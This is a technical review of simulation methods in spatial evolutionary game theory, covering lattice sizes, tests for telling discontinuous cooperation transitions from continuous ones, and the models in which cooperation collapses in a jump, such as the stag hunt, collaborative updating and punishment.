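The starting arrangement needs more care in games with more than two strategies. Szolnoki and Perc (2013), in *Correlation of positive and negative reciprocity fails to confer an evolutionary advantage*, report that a random start may miss the most stable outcome even on a lattice of side 7,200. They therefore also used prepared starts, which place large areas of different strategies next to each other so that no strategy dies out before it can compete. With a prepared start, they could follow one competition between strategies on a lattice of side 150.

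Published studies differ widely in their settings:

| Study | Game | Side of lattice | Steps | Runs per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saif and Gade, some phase diagrams | Prisoner's dilemma with random defection | 60 | 1,000 discarded | 50 |
| Santos and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | 100–200 | 100,000 discarded, up to 100,000 averaged | 200–400 |
| Hauert and Szabó | Prisoner's dilemma, cost scaling | 400–1,000 | 10,000–1,000,000 averaged | not given |
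| Shen and colleagues | Optional public goods game | 50–800 | 100,000, of which 5,000 averaged | 100 |
| Szolnoki and Perc | Public goods game with reward and punishment | 400–7,200 | 10,000–100,000 discarded | not given |
| Szolnoki and Perc | Public goods game with punishment by both sides | 400–6,000 | 10,000–1,000,000 discarded | not given |

A lattice of side 60 is enough for a rough map, since the estimated blur of 0.004 is small compared with the thresholds of 0.1 to 0.3 that Saif and Gade were locating. For large lattices, run length becomes the limit. A lattice of side 1,000 needs about 200,000 steps at a directed percolation threshold, and the longest runs of Hauert and Szabó exceed that. A lattice of side 7,200 would need several million steps, far more than any study in the table used, so at a threshold its density would still be falling when the measurement began.

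## Rules and games in which cooperation drops in a true jump

On a finite lattice, the average density of cooperators changes smoothly with the temptation b even if the transition is discontinuous. *Generic finite size scaling for discontinuous nonequilibrium phase transitions into absorbing states* (2015) makes this point about absorbing states in general, and adds that long-lived temporary states can make it unclear whether an apparent jump is real. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs. Near a discontinuous transition, a state with many cooperators and a state with none can both last for a very long time at the same payoffs, whereas near a continuous transition only one state lasts on each side of the threshold.

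### Four tests for a jump

The simplest test is to start runs at one value of b from different mixtures, say 10 and 90 per cent cooperators, and compare the long-run densities. On a small lattice, a run that starts with few cooperators can lose them all by chance before they form clusters, and this looks like a second lasting state. A random start can also miss the correct outcome. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* describes a public goods game in which some players pay into a fund for punishing defectors. A random start left only punishers, while a prepared start led to a lasting mixture of punishers, ordinary cooperators and defectors. The mixture is the correct outcome, so the two results do not mean the game has two stable states.

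A hysteresis test raises b in small steps, lowers it again, and checks whether the density of cooperators follows a different path on the way back. The program has to keep a few cooperators alive, because cooperation can't return once every site defects. Near a continuous transition, the density also traces a loop, because the lattice responds too slowly to keep up with b. At a real jump, a chance fluctuation can carry a small lattice from one state to the other, which closes the loop. A loop is convincing evidence of a jump only if it persists on larger lattices and with longer waits at each step.

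A third test is to plot a histogram of the density. *Effect of diffusion in simple discontinuous absorbing transition models* (2014) reports two peaks near a discontinuous transition, one for the absorbing state and one for the active state, with the active peak centred at a density of 0.405 in one case. *Nonequilibrium phase transition of a one dimensional system reaches the absorbing state* (2023) finds one peak at the continuous transition and two at the discontinuous transition of a single model. In a lattice game, the peak at zero is weak evidence of a jump, because near any threshold some runs on a small lattice have lost their cooperators and others have not, so a histogram over runs has two peaks whatever the type of transition. An upper peak that stays at the same density as the lattice grows is better evidence.

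Comparing lattice sizes is the most informative test. *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026) applies it to a model of spreading behaviour on random networks. The peak in the fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of nodes N, and the apparent threshold shifted in proportion to 1/N. The table compares these patterns for a jump, translated to a square lattice, with those that follow from the directed percolation exponents.

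| When the side of the lattice doubles | At a jump | At a directed percolation transition |
|---|---|---|
| Density in surviving runs at the threshold | stays the same | falls to 57% |
| Peak in the fluctuations of the density | grows 4-fold | grows 1.3-fold |
| Distance from the apparent to the true threshold | shrinks to 25% | shrinks to 39% |

The shift of the threshold with lattice size is the least clear way to tell a jump from a continuous transition. If the lattices differ in side by only a factor of two or three, a continuous transition can produce a shift that looks like that of a jump. A density that stays the same between two small lattices is also weak evidence, since both lattices may be smaller than the correlation length or the critical cluster.

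### A jump in the original game

Cooperation can collapse in a jump in the plain two-strategy game. Saif and Gade found such a collapse under unconditional imitation at b = 1.83, when too few players revise their strategies in each step. Before collapsing, the density of cooperators stayed at a positive level for a time that grew exponentially as p, the probability that a player revises in a given step, approached the value above which cooperators survive. At a continuous transition, the density would instead decline as a power of time.

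They also calculated the Binder cumulant, 1 − ⟨ρ⁴⟩/(3⟨ρ²⟩²), for several lattice sizes L. It equals 2/3 if the density ρ hardly varies, and 1/3 if the lattice spends half its time in one active state and half with no cooperators. The cumulant had a clear minimum. They used its position, which shifted in proportion to 1/L², to estimate the threshold in p. The minimum alone is weaker evidence of a jump than it seems, because runs in which cooperators die out lower the cumulant at any absorbing transition, including continuous ones.

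The hysteresis test used a lattice of side 200, with 0.05 per cent of sites kept cooperating and p changed in steps of 0.005. The density followed a loop, which shrank when the wait at each step was longer. Varying the starting share of cooperators between 50 and 90 per cent had no effect, but starts with so many cooperators are a poor test for a second state that needs few. The evidence for a jump is good overall, although no single test is conclusive.

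The jump appears as p changes with b held fixed. No break point lies between b = 9/5 and b = 2, so the same threshold in p should apply throughout that interval. At p = 0.8, for example, cooperators would survive just below b = 9/5 and die out just above it. A curve of cooperation against b at that p would therefore drop at this break point, for the same reason that the fully deterministic curve has steps.

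### Boundaries that move as a whole

Noisy pairwise imitation can also make cooperation drop in a jump, even with only two strategies and no extra mechanism. This happens on the ring that Szabó and colleagues studied, where each player has two neighbours on each side.

The reason is easiest to see at very low noise. Suppose cooperators fill the left part of the ring and defectors the right. The last cooperator earns 2 and the one behind it earns 3, while the first defector earns 2b and the second earns b. If b is slightly above 1, the first defector beats the last cooperator but loses to the one behind it, so these contests alone move the boundary left as often as right. The second defector can also copy the last cooperator, which leaves the first defector between cooperators. The first defector then earns 3b, more than any cooperator it can meet, so the defectors regain the lost ground and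 sometimes more, and on average the boundary moves towards the cooperators. If b is slightly below 1, 3b is less than 3 and the boundary moves the other way.

At a given b, every boundary on the ring moves, on average, in favor of the same strategy, so that strategy eventually takes over the whole ring. As b passes the threshold, the average velocity of the boundaries passes smoothly through zero, but the final density of cooperators jumps from one to zero.

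On the square lattice, cooperators can persist without any boundary sweeping across it, because their colonies split as well as vanish. *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation* compares the colonies to random walkers that branch and unite. The colonies become rarer as b approaches the threshold, so the density of cooperators falls to zero continuously.

### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff, but cooperating is risky. With R = 1 and P = 0, T is below 1 and S is below 0, so a player's best reply is to match the opponent's strategy. *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation* shows a discontinuous transition in this region on the four-neighbour lattice at noise K = 0.25, while cooperators or defectors die out continuously where the two strategies can coexist. *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates* (2010)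 also finds a discontinuous transition in the stag hunt under all three update rules it compares.

Szabó, Varga and Szabó (2016), in *Anisotropic invasion and its consequences in two-strategy evolutionary games*, measured how fast the boundaries move. They prepared lattices of side 1,000 with strips of each strategy and averaged over 100 runs. In one example, the payoffs are T = −1.06 and S = −2.19 in the scaling used here, with K = 0.32. This game is far from the prisoner's dilemma, because a defector loses by meeting a cooperator.

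| Boundary | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Chance that the defector copies the cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical | 3 + S = 0.81 | T = −1.06 | 0.997 |
| Diagonal | 2 + 2S = −2.38 | 2T = −2.13 | 0.31 |

Cooperators advance along horizontal and vertical boundaries, and defectors advance along diagonal ones. A round island of either strategy therefore becomes a square whose sides all retreat, and it shrinks. Neither strategy can take over the lattice by growing from an island.

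The outcome depends on which strategy forms the sea, the connected region that spans the lattice. All the islands in the sea vanish, along with the lakes within them. On a large lattice, the strategy that holds more than half of the sites after the early, disordered phase forms the sea. The cooperators' share falls during this phase, so they need to start with about 53.6 per cent of the sites to win. When they started with 54 per cent, either strategy could win on lattices of side 100 to 400, but the probability that cooperators died out tended to zero as the lattice grew.

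Simulations that start from equal numbers of cooperators and defectors would find only the all-defector state at these payoffs. Szabó and colleagues warn that the usual method, which restarts from a half-and-half mixture each time the payoffs change, cannot reveal this kind of dependence on the starting state. In their series of games, cooperators win along every boundary if S is above about −2.14, and defectors do if S is below about −2.93. Either outcome is possible between these points, where T falls from −1.05 to −1.31. The range is wider at low noise. At ten times the noise, cooperators' islands at the table's payoffs grew instead of shrinking.

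The range exists because players imitate. *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games* (2011) examines players who compare their own two options instead of copying a neighbour, and finds a single line of discontinuous transitions at S = T − 1. On this line, both strategies earn the same against neighbours who are half cooperators and half defectors. Below it, defection is the safer, or risk-dominant, choice. At S = −0.5, for instance, the population switches from all cooperators to all defectors at T = 0.5, before the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

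A scan that starts in the stag hunt, at low T with S clearly negative, can cross a true jump. The usual scan for the cooperation curve, with S = 0 and b rising from 1, never enters the stag hunt, so this does not apply to it.

### Jumps that come from an added mechanism

In several models, cooperation jumps once an extra feature is added to the prisoner's dilemma. In *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty, 2026), neighbours can revise their strategies together. The model has 100 players on a ring, each with one neighbour on either side, and a game with benefit B and cost c. With probability p, a revising player pairs with a neighbour, and the two switch to any combination that leaves neither worse off and at least one better off. Otherwise, the player chooses its best reply, which is always to defect. Each point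 in the paper's diagram is an average over 500 runs of 10,000 revisions, starting with half the players cooperating.

Two neighbouring defectors gain by switching to cooperation together if B exceeds 2c, because each receives B from the other and pays c to each of its two neighbours. When B falls below 2c, cooperation disappears in a jump whose size depends on p. Das Bairagya and colleagues' formula for the long-run share of cooperators gives 16 per cent just above this threshold at p = 0.1, 50 per cent at p = 0.5 and 73 per cent at p = 0.9. If B stays above 2c and p falls to zero, the share falls continuously and is roughly 2p when p is small.

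The same model can therefore have either kind of transition, depending on which parameter changes. Its jump resembles the deterministic steps because only the sign of B − 2c affects what a pair does. Joint revision can also create cooperators where none exist, so all-defect is not an absorbing state above the threshold. The result does not apply to a population that only imitates.

*Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation* (Lee, Jeong and Lee, 2026) scales each payoff by the wealth of the poorer of the two players. The players are on a ring of 4,000 sites, and each player's two neighbours compete to pass their strategies to it. When wealth has no effect, cooperators win if the cost is below half the gross benefit. The wealth effect raises this threshold to about 0.695 of the gross benefit when each payoff is about 1 per cent of wealth and selection is moderately strong.

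Cooperators retreat at first, but those behind the boundary accumulate wealth by playing with one another. Just below the threshold, the retreat stalls, the difference in wealth across the boundary builds up, and the cooperators spread until they fill the ring. Just above it, the boundary never stays in one place long enough for this to happen. The ratio of wealth between neighbours at the boundary jumps at the threshold. Wealth moves the threshold and changes how the boundary behaves, but the final density of cooperators switches between all and none even without it, because every run on the ring ends with a single strategy.

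Punishment can make both cooperation and defection stable at the same payoffs. *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (Hintze and Adami, 2012) simulates 1,024 players who meet in random groups of five, with no lattice. A defector whose partners all punish loses 0.8, and a punisher whose partners all defect loses 0.2. Defectors meet more punishment as cooperators become more common, so cooperation then does better. If every cooperator always punished, a population of all cooperators and a population of all defectors would both be stable for any multiplier of the common pot between 1 and 6.

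In the simulations, the tendency to punish evolved along with cooperation. As the multiplier fell, cooperation gave way to defection at about 4.15, but as it rose again, defection persisted well beyond that point. Hintze and Adami also found a weaker loop without punishment. Their theory has no second stable state in that case, so the loop probably comes from a slow response, which a hysteresis test on its own can mistake for a true jump. Random mutation, at 2 per cent per gene, and the finite population smoothed the jump that the theory predicts.

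Group games can be bistable without punishment if the benefits grow more than proportionally with the number of cooperators. *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games* (2026) finds a wide hysteresis loop and two peaks in the distribution of final densities when groups are arranged at random. The loop did not shrink when the population grew from 500 to 800 players, though a 60 per cent increase is a modest test. When the smaller subsets of each group also interacted, the loop narrowed and the two peaks merged into a broad spread of outcomes, which does not clearly match either a jump or a continuous transition.

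In *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, the payoffs depend on the current share of cooperators in the whole population, and the advantage switches from one strategy to the other when that share passes one half. The simulations use a 100 × 100 lattice with four neighbours, R = 3, S = 1 and a noise of 0.01, and average 50 runs. With P = 0, every player cooperates until T reaches about 3, where the density of cooperators falls sharply to about 0.18. This case is a snowdrift game because S is greater than P.

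At such low noise, the higher earner wins nearly every contest, so steps like those of the deterministic model are expected. At T = 3.5, the average density of cooperators settles near 0.20 when runs start with more than about 15 per cent cooperators, and near 0.04 when they start with fewer. The lower value could be a second lasting state with cooperators. It could also be an effect of averaging, because each curve averages 20 runs, and the average would be 0.04 if four runs ended at 0.20 and the other 16 lost all their cooperators. A histogram of the separate runs would distinguish these possibilities. With P = 2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma when T is above 3, the density settles near 0.35 whatever the starting share.
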